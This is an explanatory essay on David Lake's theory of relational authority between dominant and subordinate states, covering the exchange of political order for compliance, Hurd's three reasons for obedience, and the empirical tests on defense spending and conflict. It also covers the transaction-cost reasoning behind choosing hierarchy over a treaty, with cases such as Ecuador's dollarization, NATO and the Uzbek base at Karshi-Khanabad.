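# Relational Authority: The Social Contract Between Dominant and Subordinate States

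## What does it mean for one state to have authority over another?

In the study of international relations, relational authority is one state's right to command another, based on a continuing exchange between them. The stronger state provides a political order, which means protection from violence, secure property and some assurance that promises will be kept. In return, the weaker state complies with the commands that this order requires, and so gives up some control over its security or economic policy. David Lake, a political scientist at the University of California, San Diego, who has worked on the idea since the 1990s, calls the stronger state dominant and the weaker one subordinate. Most scholars in his field assume instead that no state has authority over any other.

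Ecuador shows what such a relation might look like. In 2000 it replaced its own currency with the US dollar. Its central bank can no longer issue money at will or move the exchange rate, so Ecuador's monetary conditions depend heavily on decisions the US Federal Reserve makes for the American economy. Lake (2009), in *Regional hierarchy*, counts 13 countries that had merged their currencies with the dollar in 2000, nine of them in Latin America. Some had adopted the dollar outright, and others had set up a currency board, which ties local money to the dollar at a fixed rate. In his view, the citizens of such a country have granted another state authority over their monetary policy.

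Foreign troops can give the dominant state a similar say over security. The American soldiers whom the US long kept near South Korea's northern border would have drawn it into any war that the North started. They also kept the South from provoking one, which mattered in the early Cold War. Ecuador accepts a US say over its money but has been much less willing to accept anything that looks like a say over its defense. Its voters rejected foreign military bases in a referendum in November 2025. *Noboa Faces Ecuador Referendum 2026 Reset After Voters Reject Foreign Bases* (Ruiz, 2026) describes the result as a setback the president still had to work around. A year after the vote, President Daniel Noboa denied that the US had a base in the country, saying that the American personnel and aircraft there were engaged in temporary cooperation (La República EC, *Noboa niega que EE.UU tenga una base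 militar en Ecuador*, 2026).

### Anarchy above, authority between

International relations scholars usually call the system of states anarchic. They mean that no one has the right to command all states the way a government commands its citizens, not that the system is chaotic. Kenneth Waltz's *Theory of International Politics* (1979), the best-known statement of this view, treats anarchy as the ordering principle of the system.

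Lake accepts that the international system is anarchic, which he calls a truism in the absence of a world government. But he rejects the inference that every relation within the system must also be anarchic. That inference is a fallacy of division, which assumes that whatever is true of a whole must be true of its parts. A market has no boss, for example, but the firms within it do. Similarly, a world with no government over all states can contain pairs of states in which one has authority over the other, and evidence is needed to determine whether it does.

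This is a fairly modest claim, and others have gone further. Hurd (1999), in *Legitimacy and Authority in International Politics*, argues that once states accept an international rule or body as legitimate, it becomes an authority, and "anarchy" no longer describes the system. According to Daase, Deitelhoff and Witt (2023), in *The Elephant in the Room of International Relations*, the theorist Jack Donnelly denies that hierarchy and anarchy were ever opposites. Anarchy, from its Greek roots, means having no leader or no rule, and one can rank states from top to bottom without settling whether anybody rules. This is a good objection to using "hierarchy" for any inequality of wealth or standing, but it is weaker against Lake, who uses the word only for relations in which one side has the right to give orders.

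### Three reasons to obey

A weaker state may do what a stronger one wants for reasons other than authority. Hurd distinguishes three reasons for following a rule: fear of punishment (coercion), a judgment that compliance is beneficial (self-interest), and a belief that the rule is legitimate and ought to be obeyed (legitimacy).

Coercion, self-interest and legitimacy produce different patterns of compliance. Under coercion, Hurd expects the powerful party to spend heavily on surveillance and enforcement, and compliance to drop when enforcement lapses. Force also breeds resentment, so each use of it makes willing compliance less likely the next time. A self-interested actor compares the benefits of complying and refusing, and one would expect it to stop complying when refusing offers more. Under legitimacy, the actor has come to believe that it ought to comply, perhaps because of what the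 rule contains or who made it and how, and that belief shapes what the actor takes its interests to be. Hurd concedes that nobody can directly observe an actor's thinking, and that the three rarely occur in pure form.

Ecuador's use of the dollar looks like a weak case of authority by this test. The US doesn't need to order Ecuador to keep the dollar. Self-interest seems to be enough, since Ecuador has its own reasons to want stable money and returning to a national currency would be costly and risky. Lake would answer that the tie gives the US real control, and that a country that keeps such a tie for decades has come to accept that control. He similarly infers that a government that fails over the long term to diversify its trading partners has tacitly accepted the influence of the main one. The inference is shaky, since a government may fail to diversify because it has nobody else to trade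 with.

### Authority from an office and authority from an exchange

Lake defines political authority as rightful or legitimate rule. A ruler with authority has a right to command a subordinate, and the subordinate therefore has a duty to comply if it can. If the subordinate refuses, the ruler has a right to enforce the command. A mugger lacks authority even if he gets the wallet, because his victim has no duty to hand it over and he has no right to punish a victim who runs.

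On the familiar formal-legal view, the right to command comes from an existing law or institution. Lake's example is Arnold Schwarzenegger, an action-film actor who became governor of California by winning a recall election against more than 100 other candidates. He gained authority not because he had changed, but because a lawful procedure put him into an office whose powers already existed. On this view, no country has authority over another, because no law appoints the United States or anyone else to command other countries. Bodies that states have set up by treaty can still have authority. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Authority* takes this view, and names the World Trade Organization and the United Nations Security Council as examples.

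Lake thinks the formal-legal conception suits established regimes under the rule of law but misses other sources of authority. The founders of a state, for example, cannot hold office under a constitution that nobody has written yet. For such cases he turns to relational authority, which develops through practice. The ruler supplies an order that the ruled value, and the ruled comply with the demands needed to maintain it. The arrangement is an equilibrium, meaning it lasts as long as each side does better by keeping to it than by leaving it. Lake applies to states a version of the account that Hobbes and Locke gave of individuals and their government.

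Hurd classes exchange and contract under self-interest, his second reason for compliance, while Lake bases legitimacy, the third, on an exchange. If B complies because the order is worth what B gives up for it, it is unclear why B also has a duty to comply. Lake argues that authority never holds between a ruler and a single subject. It comes from a group whose members regard the ruler's commands as rightful, and their backing lets the ruler punish anyone who refuses. A person who gets nothing from a particular command, or who rejects the ruler altogether, therefore still faces an obligation that everyone around him recognizes.

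Lake takes two votes on Cuba after its revolution as a sign that other subordinate states upheld Washington's right to discipline one of their number. In 1962 the Organization of American States, a regional body that included the US and most of its neighbors, declared Marxism-Leninism incompatible with the inter-American system, and only Cuba voted against. In 1964 the organization voted for mandatory sanctions on all trade with the island except food and medicine. Lake may be right, but a small government that merely feared Washington would have voted the same way, so the votes alone don't show that these states accepted its authority.

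### Accepted authority and justified authority

"Rightful" can report a belief or express a moral judgment. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Authority* (2004), in its 2025 revision, distinguishes the two. A state has de facto authority if it maintains public order and people generally obey it because many of them, or enough of the important ones, think it has a right to rule. It has authority in the normative sense only if it actually has that right. According to the entry, scholars outside political philosophy often write "legitimate authority" when they mean the de facto kind.

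Lake's theory concerns de facto authority. Its three parts (command, duty and enforcement) look much like what philosophers call a right to rule, but on his account they hold because the parties accept them. Hurd explicitly uses "legitimate" without judging whether an outside observer would find a rule just. A population can accept a bad bargain, and if it rejects a fair one, there is no authority in this sense.

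Philosophers add a test that is useful even for the descriptive claim. On most of their accounts, an authoritative command is a content-independent reason to act, meaning that the duty comes from who issued the command, whatever it requires within the issuer's range. Robert Paul Wolff, whom the encyclopedia quotes, described this as doing what someone tells you "because he tells you to do it". The test distinguishes between refusals that look identical from outside. A state that turns down an alliance with a rival power because the alliance looks unwise is not obeying anyone. It is subject to authority if it would have liked the alliance but turns it down because the dominant state has ruled such alliances out, and it accepts the dominant state's right to do so.

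Some critics would rather not use "authority" in the descriptive sense at all. Voelsen and Schettler (2019), in *International political authority*, object that scholars who extend the term to other forms of power lose a moral standard for judging those forms. This is a real problem, but defining the term clearly avoids most of it. Here, "authority" means power that the parties accept as rightful, whether or not they ought to.

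### Hierarchy as a matter of degree

Authority need not cover everything. Lake pictures the things B might do as a numbered list. A may have authority over actions 1 to 5, while actions 6 and up remain B's own business. Perhaps B grants that A may forbid it to ally with third parties, but not that A may order it to join a war. If A later acquires a say over actions 6 to 8 as well, including that order to fight, its hierarchy over B has grown. Hierarchy, in this sense, is simply the extent of one state's authority over another, and Lake measures it by the number of actions that A can rightfully regulate. (The numbers only illustrate the idea. A plain count also treats every action alike, though a say over going to war surely outweighs a say over tariffs on shoes.)

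A's authority over B can range from none to the right to regulate everything B does. When A has none, B has the textbook ideal of sovereignty and the relation between them is anarchic. Most real cases fall in between, and Lake sorts them by security and economic relations. Security relations run from ordinary diplomacy through spheres of influence, in which the subordinate may not ally with other great powers, to protectorates, in which the dominant state regulates broad areas of security policy. Economic relations run from market exchange through economic zones, which restrict dealings with other great powers, to dependencies, in which the dominant state regulates broad areas of economic policy. An empire combines extensive control of both. A country can also be highly subordinate in one area and much less so in the other, which Ecuador's voters seem to prefer.

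Daase and colleagues contrast Lake's contractual account, in which states bargain their way into unequal roles, with a structural one, in which states come into existence already ranked by the old inequalities of empire, racism and the distribution of wealth. Scholars who take the contractual view see hierarchy as a solution to disorder, while those who take the structural view tend to see it as the problem. *Four Conceptions of Authority in International Relations* (Kustermans and Horemans, 2021) likewise lists contract as only one of four ways in which scholars understand international authority. Both accounts may be true of the same pair of states, because a bargain can be genuine and still start from positions that neither government chose.

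### Where the idea came from

Lake first studied a different question, whether an open world economy needs a single leading state to sustain it. Jung and Wong (2016), in *David A. Lake*, a profile by two of his former students, trace his change of direction to a weekly lunch of political economists at the University of California, Los Angeles. At one lunch, the group discussed the economist Oliver Williamson, who had asked why some business takes place between independent firms and some inside a single firm under one management. Lake saw that he could ask the same question about states.

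*Anarchy, hierarchy, and the variety of international relations* (Lake 1996) placed security relations on a line from anarchic alliances to hierarchic empires, according to who held the residual rights of control, the rights to decide whatever an agreement leaves unsettled. Lake tried the theory on the early postwar years, comparing American relations with Western Europe to Soviet relations with Eastern Europe. His later book, *Entangling Relations* (1999), applied it to American foreign policy across the twentieth century.

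At this stage the theory was mainly about control and its costs. Legitimacy became central later, in Lake's *Escape from the State of Nature* (2007) and *Hierarchy in International Relations* (2009). He drew on contractual theories of the state, particularly Douglass North's *Structure and Change in Economic History* (1981) and Margaret Levi's *Of Rule and Revenue* (1988). Both describe rulers as exchanging protection and other services for revenue and compliance, and Lake applied this idea to relations between dominant and subordinate states.

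Lake's most recent book on the subject, *Indirect Rule* (2024), examines politics inside the subordinate state, where the dominant state supports a domestic group that wants similar policies. Zürn (2025), in *Forms of Hierarchy in International Relations*, ranks the book among the five most significant theoretical contributions to the field in two decades, but objects that its focus on what actors want plays down the history that made them want it.

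The newer work is also hard to reconcile with the older definitions. *How to Run an Empire* (Lake 2020), a set of conference slides that preceded the book, states that where the allied group is small, indirect rule will be autocratic and the hierarchy illegitimate. Under the 2009 definitions, a hierarchy could not be illegitimate, because hierarchy was defined as authority and authority as legitimate. The two could be reconciled if the small group accepts the dominant state's commands as rightful and most of the population does not, but then "the subordinate state" no longer refers to a single party to the exchange.

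## What does each side give and get, and does the record show it?

The exchange has fairly definite terms, leaving aside for now who inside the weaker state agrees to it. The dominant state supplies political order. Lake takes the three parts of that order from Hedley Bull's *The Anarchical Society* (1977), a classic study of how states coexist without a government over them. For a small country, order might mean that its neighbors don't invade, that foreign governments don't seize its ships, and that its trade agreements hold. Bull allows for some disorder. Property, for instance, can be challenged, as long as the challenges are not constant or unlimited.

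To provide all this, the dominant state needs ships and aircraft that can reach the region and bases to operate from. It also has to settle quarrels among the countries it protects, and it may have to fight a war it would otherwise have stayed out of.

In return, the subordinate state gives up some rights, such as the right to ally with a rival great power or to run its own monetary policy, and obeys the dominant state's commands on those matters. It also acknowledges the dominant state's right to rule, which greatly reduces the need for enforcement.

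A command that only enriched the dominant state would fall outside the bargain because the order doesn't require it, though the two sides may well disagree about what the order requires. *Rightful Rules* (Lake 2010) applies the same formula to two bodies without armies: the World Trade Organization, which has authority over its members, and credit rating agencies, which have authority over corporate and government borrowers.

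Subordinates also differ in how much they give. Van Beek, Lopate and colleagues (2025), in *Hierarchy and war*, built a computer model in which states give "tribute" in return for security, in forms such as basing rights, votes at the United Nations and changes of policy. A state gives more if its system of government differs a lot from the dominant state's, because that makes it harder to govern, and less if it has a useful location or valuable resources. They suggest that without its oil, Saudi Arabia would probably not have the world's third-largest fleet of F-15 fighters.

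### When both sides gain

No court can enforce the exchange, so the equilibrium depends on what each side expects to gain. Invented numbers make this easier to follow. Suppose a weak state values the order at 10 and its lost autonomy costs it 4. It also thinks there is a probability of 0.2 that the dominant state will abuse its position, perhaps by using its bases to topple the government, and that this would cost it 15. The expected cost of abuse is 0.2 × 15 = 3, so the weak state expects to net

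10 − 4 − 3 = 3.

If looking after itself (its outside option) is worth only 1, the subordinate state accepts. If the probability of abuse is 0.4 instead, the expected cost is 6 and the net value is 0, so it refuses. The break-even probability is one third.

The dominant state does a similar calculation. Suppose compliance is worth 7 to it and the order costs 5 to supply. It nets 2 if the weaker state accepts and nothing if the weaker state refuses, so it should be willing to spend up to 2 on making itself less threatening, for instance by accepting limits on what its troops may do. In this sense, restraint is part of the price it pays. It could also ask for less. But when the probability of abuse is 0.4, reducing the cost in autonomy from 4 to 3 would only bring the weaker state level with going it alone, while halving the risk of abuse would be worth 3 to it. (Whether the weaker state can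 believe a promise of restraint is a further problem, one of commitment.)

Now suppose a hostile neighbor builds up its army, and the value of going it alone falls from 1 to −1. The weak state will accept even at a probability of 0.4, because 0 is better than −1, although it likes the terms no more than before. Accepting a bargain therefore shows only that the alternative was worse. By the same logic, frightened states should be more subordinate than safe ones, all else equal, which complicates any test of the theory.

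The dominant state must also keep its side of the contract, or subordinates have no reason to keep complying. Lake expects it to defend subordinates more often than it defends other states, but not every time, because a country with an unconditional guarantee could start conflicts and leave its protector to fight them. It has to defend enough subordinates that the rest still expect to gain on average.

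### Why the bargains cluster by region

The United States has some authority over nearly every country in the Americas, and after the Second World War it extended this to Western Europe. It has had very little in South Asia and southern Africa. Lake expects this kind of clustering, partly because order spills over borders. A great power that deters an attack on one country also makes the neighbors safer, even if they give up nothing. The great power would prefer to get something in return. It can threaten to side with its existing subordinate in disputes with the neighbors, which gives them a reason to become subordinates too. Lake adds that, at an extreme, it can threaten them with force.

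West Germany was the main case in the early Cold War. By occupying and defending it, the US protected the Germans from the Soviet Union and the rest of Western Europe from the Germans. American officials worried that the other Europeans would accept this protection and contribute little, so the US insisted on Article 3 of the North Atlantic Treaty, which committed members to "self-help and mutual aid". In an annual review, each member had to explain publicly why it had missed its defense targets. An American general always commanded the alliance's forces in Europe, and countries that took American military aid had to grant facilities and operating rights in return. Washington could also threaten to rearm Germany by itself if the others did not cooperate.

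Most of the cost of protecting a region goes on the fleet, the aircraft and the first bases, so a great power that already has these can protect another country nearby cheaply. The United States used its bases in Panama to overthrow Manuel Noriega, Panama's ruler, in 1989, and earlier to train and supply the Contras, rebels fighting the government of Nicaragua. In the invented example, order costs 5 units. If 4 of these go on the fleet and bases and only 1 on the particular country, protecting one country costs 5, but protecting two costs 6, or 3 each. The dominant state can pass on some of the saving by asking each country to give up less autonomy, and both sides gain. The saving has limits, since a base in Central America is not much use in northeast Asia.

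A dominant state can also discipline a subordinate more easily when it has several in the same region. When the US invaded the Dominican Republic in 1965, the Organization of American States created an Inter-American Peace Force within days, and a few weeks later the operation was formally multinational, under Brazilian command. The Latin American contingent was always less than 14% as large as the American one. Lake considers its importance symbolic, which seems right, although it is open to the same doubt as the votes on Cuba.

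### Measuring subordination

To test these claims, Lake uses four measures of how subordinate countries were to the United States from 1950 to 2000.

| Measure | How Lake calculates it | Highest score in 1995 |
|---|---|---|
| Troops | US troops in the country, divided by its population | Panama |
| Independent alliances | 1 divided by the number of the country's allies that are not also US allies, counting the country itself as one; zero if it has no alliance with the US | Nearly all of the Americas and Western Europe |
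| Exchange rate | Four steps, from a floating currency up to a currency board or use of the dollar itself | 11 countries, mostly in the Caribbean and Central America |
| Trade dependence | Trade with the US as a share of GDP, minus the same ratios for the other permanent members of the UN Security Council; never below zero | Canada |

He adds the troop and alliance scores to form an index of security hierarchy, and the exchange rate and trade scores to form an index of economic hierarchy. He scales each index so that its highest value in 1995 is 1. Panama ranked highest on security that year, and Canada ranked highest on economics. Canada's position is a little odd, since it would trade mostly with the US under almost any political arrangement.

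American troops raise a more serious difficulty because they are both the protection the host receives and the control it gives up. If countries with more American troops spend less on defense, American protection may be replacing their own, but that alone doesn't show that they gave up authority in return.

The alliance measure is flawed in a different way because it counts only formal treaties. It misses Saudi Arabia, Kuwait and Israel, which Lake acknowledges were US allies in practice. All three spent very heavily on defense for much of the period. Scoring them as unallied makes the countries outside American hierarchy look like bigger spenders than they were, which probably exaggerates how much subordinates save.

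*Hierarchy and the Provision of Order* (2021) measures hierarchy without relying on American troops. It uses networks of arms sales and commercial trade, and counts a group of countries as more hierarchical when one or a few of them have most of the influence. This measures how concentrated influence is, which isn't the same as authority either.

### Do subordinates spend less on defense?

In *Escape from the State of Nature* (2007), Lake tested the exchange by comparing states' defense effort (military spending as a share of GDP). A country that has handed part of its security to another state should be able to spend less on its military and more on other things. He found that states in hierarchical relationships have significantly lower defense effort than others, and concluded that they trade some of their sovereignty for protection.

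*Rules and Enforcement*, a chapter of online course notes, repeats the test on Lake's data. Lake used linear regression, while the chapter uses a quasi-Poisson model, which better handles figures that are mostly small but occasionally huge. It controls for the country's other alliances, income per person, level of democracy, military capabilities and involvement in disputes. The coefficient on security hierarchy is −1.46 (standard error 0.50), which means a country scoring 1 would spend about 77% less than an otherwise similar country scoring 0. The 95% confidence interval for that reduction excludes zero but is wide, running from roughly 38% to 91%.

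Economic hierarchy made no significant difference in Lake's test or in the repeat. This isn't much of a problem for the theory, because a country doesn't gain protection from invasion by tying its currency to the dollar.

A bigger problem is that the results seem to depend on differences between regions. When Lake includes a separate variable for each region, the coefficients on hierarchy are typically no longer significant. He attributes this to the clustering, because when neighbors are all subordinate to about the same degree, it is hard to separate the effect of a country's own position from the effect of its region's. He may be right, but regions also differ in many other ways. For example, most countries in Central America and the Caribbean had few powerful enemies nearby and might have spent little on defense regardless of how subordinate they were.

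In *Regions of Hierarchy and Security*, Allen, Flynn and VanDusky-Allen (2017) examined the regional effect directly, using 6,052 country-years (one country observed in one year) from 1950 to 2005. They estimated how a country's defense spending varied with the number of US troops on its territory, the average number in neighboring countries, and the combination of the two. They expected a host to save the most when its neighbors also hosted US troops, since the US would then be restraining all of them.

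The full-sample results show this pattern. Where few American troops were nearby, a larger deployment made no noticeable difference to the host's spending, and where many were nearby, it went with lower spending. At the high end, the paper puts the reduction at about half a percentage point of GDP for each 1% increase in troops. This looks like a mistake, because the model uses the logarithm of troop numbers, so half a point corresponds to multiplying the troops by about 2.7.

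The results look quite different once they divide the sample:

- Countries with no US alliance (4,058 country-years) spent less as they hosted more troops, provided that there were at least a few American troops in the region. After the Cold War this effect was no longer significant.
- US allies outside NATO (1,273 country-years) didn't change their spending.
- NATO members (721 country-years) spent more as they hosted more troops, once the average deployment in surrounding countries reached about 3,000.

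This is a problem for the simple version of the exchange, in which formal allies should be the clearest cases. Allen and colleagues suggest that non-allies had more autonomy to trade because they had not already given some up in a treaty. For NATO, they adopt Lake's earlier explanation that Washington used its authority to make members contribute more, which fits the history of the annual reviews. But if authority can lower spending outside NATO and raise it inside, we can't use the level of spending to determine whether authority exists. We would first have to establish what the US was asking each country to do, and then check whether the country did it.

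"Relational Authority" uses Egypt as its example of a non-ally. The number of American troops there grew from 136 in 1979 to over 1,000 in 1982, and Egypt's defense spending, usually 3.5% to 4.5% of GDP, fell to just over 1% in the 1990s. But Egypt also made peace with Israel, its main enemy, in 1979, which would probably have reduced spending even without American troops.

Perhaps an ally's military spending depends on whether it believes the US will defend it. DiGiuseppe and Shea (2021), in *Alliances, signals of support, and military effort*, tested this on countries other than the major powers from 1960 to 2010. They combined leaders' visits, joint exercises, arms transfers, troop deployments and other signs of American support into a single score. A defense pact with little other support made a negligible difference to spending. When support was at the 90th percentile, a pact was associated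 with spending that was lower by about 0.9% of GDP. Leaving out NATO members hardly changed the estimates.

That 0.9% comes from a comparison in which allies spend less than non-allies that receive the same amount of support. In the model that produces the figure, spending rises with support among non-allies, and the published coefficients imply that it rises slightly among allies too, so strongly supported allies don't appear to spend less than weakly supported ones. DiGiuseppe and Shea point out that danger tends to attract American support and also to raise military budgets, which could hide a real saving. That is plausible, but then the saving is an inference about what allies would have spent otherwise.

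### Who comes to whose aid?

Lower spending is one side of the exchange. The dominant state should also defend its subordinates, and they should follow it into its wars. Lake tested both in *Hierarchy in International Relations* (2009). Lake's *Data*, the page of files for the book, lists crises from two databases, one of militarized disputes between states and one of international crises, and a dataset on coalitions.

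Lake reports that the US is significantly more likely to join a crisis, or come to a state's aid in one, when that state is its subordinate. The exchange predicts this, but part of the result may follow from how he measures subordination. A country with many American troops scores high, and an attack on it puts those troops in danger. The US would have a strong reason to get involved even if the host had conceded nothing. It also tends to put troops in places it already cares about.

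Lake also reports that subordinates are more likely to join a war once the US has entered it. This is harder to dismiss, because joining someone else's war is a burden that a small country could usually avoid. Much of the compliance is symbolic, with subordinates often sending few resources or none, but Lake argues that no state declares war lightly.

His example of nearly all Latin American states following the US into both world wars is weaker than it looks. In the First World War, only eight of the twenty declared war, and Argentina, Chile and Mexico stayed neutral. In the Second, several waited until February 1945, including Peru, Venezuela and Uruguay. By then, states had to declare war by March 1 to be invited to the conference that founded the United Nations, so those governments had a very good reason of their own to do what Washington wanted.

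Lake also reports that subordinates are more open to trade, especially with other subordinates of the same dominant state. The proposed reason is that a country will risk depending on foreigners if someone reliable enforces the rules. The economic index isn't well suited to testing this because it includes trade with the US, which is also part of a country's total trade. Two countries that tie their currencies to the dollar also have an ordinary commercial reason to trade with each other, since the exchange rate between them hardly moves.

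### Is there more peace?

If dominant states supply order, their subordinates should fight less. The repeat analysis in *Rules and Enforcement* also models whether a country starts a militarized dispute in a given year. The predicted probability is up to 8% for countries at the bottom of the security index and below 1% for those scoring between 2 and 3. Scores that high are rare, and even Panama's was only 1 in 1995. At a score of 1, the coefficient implies a fall from 8% to about 3%. Economic hierarchy again had no significant effect.

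Lake compares whole regions. North America and Western Europe had the most American hierarchy and the most peaceful relations. South America came next, while East Asia, South Asia, the Middle East and southern Africa had weaker American hierarchy, or almost none, and remained places where states feared war with one another. The former Soviet region had no American hierarchy but was relatively orderly, which Lake attributes to Russian dominance there. (He was writing in 2009, long before Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, which makes that case look much worse for him.)

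Lake acknowledges one exception, ASEAN, the association of Southeast Asian states. It was founded in 1967 but developed into a system of collective security only after the US had left Vietnam and largely withdrawn from the region. Lake describes the overall pattern as a correlation, but also says that hierarchy "may be a necessary" condition for the most peaceful kind of regional order. Eight regions are very few cases to support that conclusion.

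The causation might also run the other way. In van Beek and colleagues' model, the danger of war drives states to join a hierarchy. Members of the same hierarchy rarely fight, as in the real world, but partly because hostile pairs of states sort themselves into different hierarchies. Some wars then occur between hierarchies instead of within them, and the total need not fall. Comparing members with non-members would therefore overstate how much peace the dominant state produced. The model is a simulation, so it doesn't establish that sorting explains the American record, but it does show that the peacefulness of subordinates is weak evidence that the dominant state provides order.

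### What would tell an exchange from the alternatives?

Free-riding is the most obvious alternative explanation for low defense spending. The economists Mancur Olson and Richard Zeckhauser argued in 1966 that small members of an alliance will contribute little because the large member will provide most of the defense anyway. A free rider saves money as a subordinate does, but it has no reason to give up rights or follow its protector into a distant war. Low spending combined with willingness to join such wars is therefore better evidence for an exchange than either alone, and it would be more convincing if the same countries showed both.

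A shared enemy could explain the subordinates' loyalty, since countries that fear the same rival will fight on the same side without anyone commanding them. But we would also expect these countries to arm themselves more heavily, unless a protector makes this unnecessary. A clearer test is whether subordinates join wars against countries they don't fear, and the Latin American declarations of war in 1917 and 1918 are better evidence of this than those of 1945.

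Pressure is harder to rule out because it produces compliance on nearly every subject, even when complying goes against a country's interests. A government might host bases, avoid other alliances and send a token force to a war because it fears the consequences of refusing. Such a government would score as highly subordinate on Lake's measures. Lake infers acceptance from long-standing ties, but a frightened government would maintain those ties too. Compliance should weaken when the threat of punishment fades if it rests on pressure, and when the protection weakens if it is part of an exchange.

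A good test would measure the protection a country receives separately from the rights it gives up, then look for cases in which the US reduced that protection for reasons unrelated to that country. If the country had exchanged rights for protection, it should take back some of those rights, whereas a free rider would just spend more on its own defense.

South Korea illustrates how hard it would be to find a clean case. In June 2018, President Trump announced an end to joint military exercises there, hoping to win concessions from North Korea on nuclear weapons. Soon afterward, DiGiuseppe and Shea recount, South Korea announced plans for its own aircraft carrier and a 10% increase in military spending, citing an uncertain security environment, but a state that had been free riding on American protection would also have built up its military. Seoul would most naturally have reclaimed wartime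 command of its own forces, which an American general would hold, but it had been asking for that since the 2000s, long before Trump's announcement.

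## Why give up control rather than sign an ordinary treaty?

A weak state that wants protection could ask for a treaty and keep all its rights, but no treaty can cover every situation. Allies may promise to help each other against an attack without settling whether a blockade counts as one, or who may use which airfield if war comes. Whoever has the right to decide these questions when they arise holds the residual rights of control.

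In an ordinary alliance, each member keeps those rights. Article 5 of the North Atlantic Treaty, which founded NATO, obliges each member to help an ally under attack by taking "such action as it deems necessary". A protectorate gives up some of those rights. Lake's *The New Sovereignty in International Relations* (2003) gives the example of the Federated States of Micronesia, a Pacific island country that has left its defense to the United States since 1986. In a full empire, the dominant state may decide everything except what it has expressly delegated.

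### From firms to states

The theory of why a state would want such rights comes from Oliver Williamson's explanation of why firms do some business in-house. In *The Economic Institutions of Capitalism* (1985), he argues that they do so largely because of the danger of opportunism. A supplier that knows a carmaker can't easily go elsewhere may demand a higher price halfway through the contract. If the two firms merge, a manager can settle such a dispute with an order. Merging makes most sense when the firms deal with each other often and the equipment involved is of little use for anything else.

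The standard example is General Motors, which took full ownership of Fisher Body, the maker of its car bodies, in 1926. Many economists have said that Fisher was exploiting GM's dependence on it, but Ronald Coase later argued that Fisher had not done so.

Lake carried this reasoning over to states in 1996. A single deal between independent states resembles a purchase on the open market, an alliance resembles a long-term supply contract, and an empire resembles a merger. Wikisum's *Lake*, a set of anonymous student notes on the article, lists four ways in which a partner can be opportunistic:

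- It can shirk, leaving others to do the work.
- It can abandon its ally when war comes.
- It can entrap its ally by starting a war and expecting help.
- It can hold its ally up, which means forcing a change in the terms once the ally depends on it.

The expected cost of opportunism is the probability that the partner acts opportunistically multiplied by the damage if it does. More hierarchy reduces this cost because it limits what the partner can do. For example, a state that has lost the right to choose its own alliances has fewer ways to abandon its partner. But more hierarchy also raises governance costs. The dominant state has more to monitor, and it must offer larger side payments to a partner that is giving up more. If the partner won't submit willingly, the dominant state has to pay for coercion instead. Lake expects states to choose the arrangement with the lowest sum of opportunism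 and governance costs.

The analogy with firms is weakest on enforcement. A firm that buys its supplier gets a legal title that a court will uphold, and the former owners take their money and leave. A dominant state has no court to uphold its claim, and the population whose rights it acquired is still there and may change its mind. This is presumably why Lake later put so much weight on legitimacy.

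### Assets that are useful in only one place

Economists call an asset specific if it loses most of its value outside a particular relationship. A naval base on a narrow strait is an example. Before building it, a great power may be able to choose among several coasts and bargain with each government. Afterward, the host knows that the great power can't move its piers, fuel tanks and runway.

Some invented numbers show how much this matters. Suppose the base costs 100 to build, is worth 120 in use, and would yield only 10 in salvage if the great power left. At first sight the project makes a profit of 20. Once the base exists, though, the great power would pay up to 110 in new demands before it preferred to leave. If it expects the host to extract half of that, or 55, its overall result is

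120 − 55 − 100 = −35,

and it doesn't build.

The host loses too, since it gets neither the rent nor the protection. It may promise not to raise its demands, but the great power has little reason to believe this if the host keeps the right to reopen the terms. Giving up that right could therefore be in the host's own interest. This is the best reason the theory offers for a weak state to surrender control that it could have kept. (It also exposes the weak state to demands from the other direction.)

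Weber's *Hierarchy Amidst Anarchy* (1997) gives a related explanation, also based on the economics of organizations. States with no authority above them may voluntarily limit their sovereignty to get assurances they need, and they can choose among security arrangements that bind them more or less tightly.

### Comparing a treaty with control

Another invented example illustrates Lake's comparison. Suppose the stronger state would lose 20 if its partner behaved opportunistically. Under a treaty, the probability of opportunism is 0.3 and governance costs are 1. Under control, the probability falls to 0.05, but governance costs rise to 4.

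| Arrangement | Expected cost of opportunism | Governance costs | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treaty | 0.3 × 20 = 6 | 1 | 7 |
| Control | 0.05 × 20 = 1 | 4 | 5 |
| Control, when governing is harder | 0.05 × 20 = 1 | 8 | 9 |

The stronger state does better with control if governance costs are 4, and better with a treaty if they are 8. The two options are equally good at 6. Governance costs include side payments to the weaker state, so if they start at 4, the stronger state can pay up to 2 more before a treaty becomes just as good. If the weaker state wants more than that to give up its autonomy, they sign a treaty.

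Specific assets change the result by raising the damage from opportunism. If that damage were 40, perhaps because the stronger state has built the base on the strait, expected damage plus governance costs would total 13 under the treaty and only 10 under even the harder form of control. Intermediate arrangements can also have a lower total than either extreme. With the original damage of 20, a limited veto over the partner's alliances might reduce the probability of opportunism to 0.1 for governance costs of 2, a total of 4.

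Power enters this calculation indirectly, through governance costs, because a weak population is easier to coerce. Even a very strong state may prefer a treaty if its partner is reliable or would be hard to govern. Spruyt (2009), in *Patterns of Regional Integration in Europe and North America*, remarks that holding Algeria was prohibitively more costly for France than keeping Diego Garcia, an island in the Indian Ocean, was for Britain. France faced a large nationalist movement, while Britain had removed the island's small population to make room for an American base. The calculation counts the removal as a low governance cost because it includes only the stronger state's costs.

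### Leasing a right instead of surrendering it

States can also divide the rights to an asset between them. Alexander Cooley and Hendrik Spruyt developed this idea in *Contracting States* (2009), using the work of the economist Oliver Hart. Spruyt's paper of the same year distinguishes control rights, which cover decisions about an asset, including whether to sell it, from use rights, which cover the benefits and costs of using it. For example, a country can keep ownership of an airfield and lease it to someone else.

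Whoever holds the residual rights gains from anything the lease does not cover. In Spruyt's example, one country gives another residual rights over a piece of territory so that the second country can extract oil. If the land later proves suitable for an airfield, the second country gets the airfield as well.

These agreements are incomplete contracts, which leave some terms for later. Spruyt expects whoever holds the residual rights to bargain hard when the parties renegotiate. He argues that this leverage can matter more than military power, and that it has put the United States at a disadvantage in talks with much weaker countries that host its bases. He also expects the parties to fill the gaps over time. But an incomplete contract can last if both sides have settled on a way to share the gains, or if neither has anyone else to deal with.

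The American base at Karshi-Khanabad in Uzbekistan shows what can happen when the host country keeps the residual rights. The US began using the base, a former Soviet airfield, in October 2001 for the war in Afghanistan. By the summer of 2005, Uzbekistan was complaining publicly that Washington had paid very little for using it. Relations had also worsened in May, when Uzbek troops killed hundreds of people in the city of Andijan and the US called for an international inquiry. Spruyt recounts that Russia signaled it would offer a security relationship that interfered less in Uzbekistan's internal affairs. In July, Uzbekistan told the Americans to leave.

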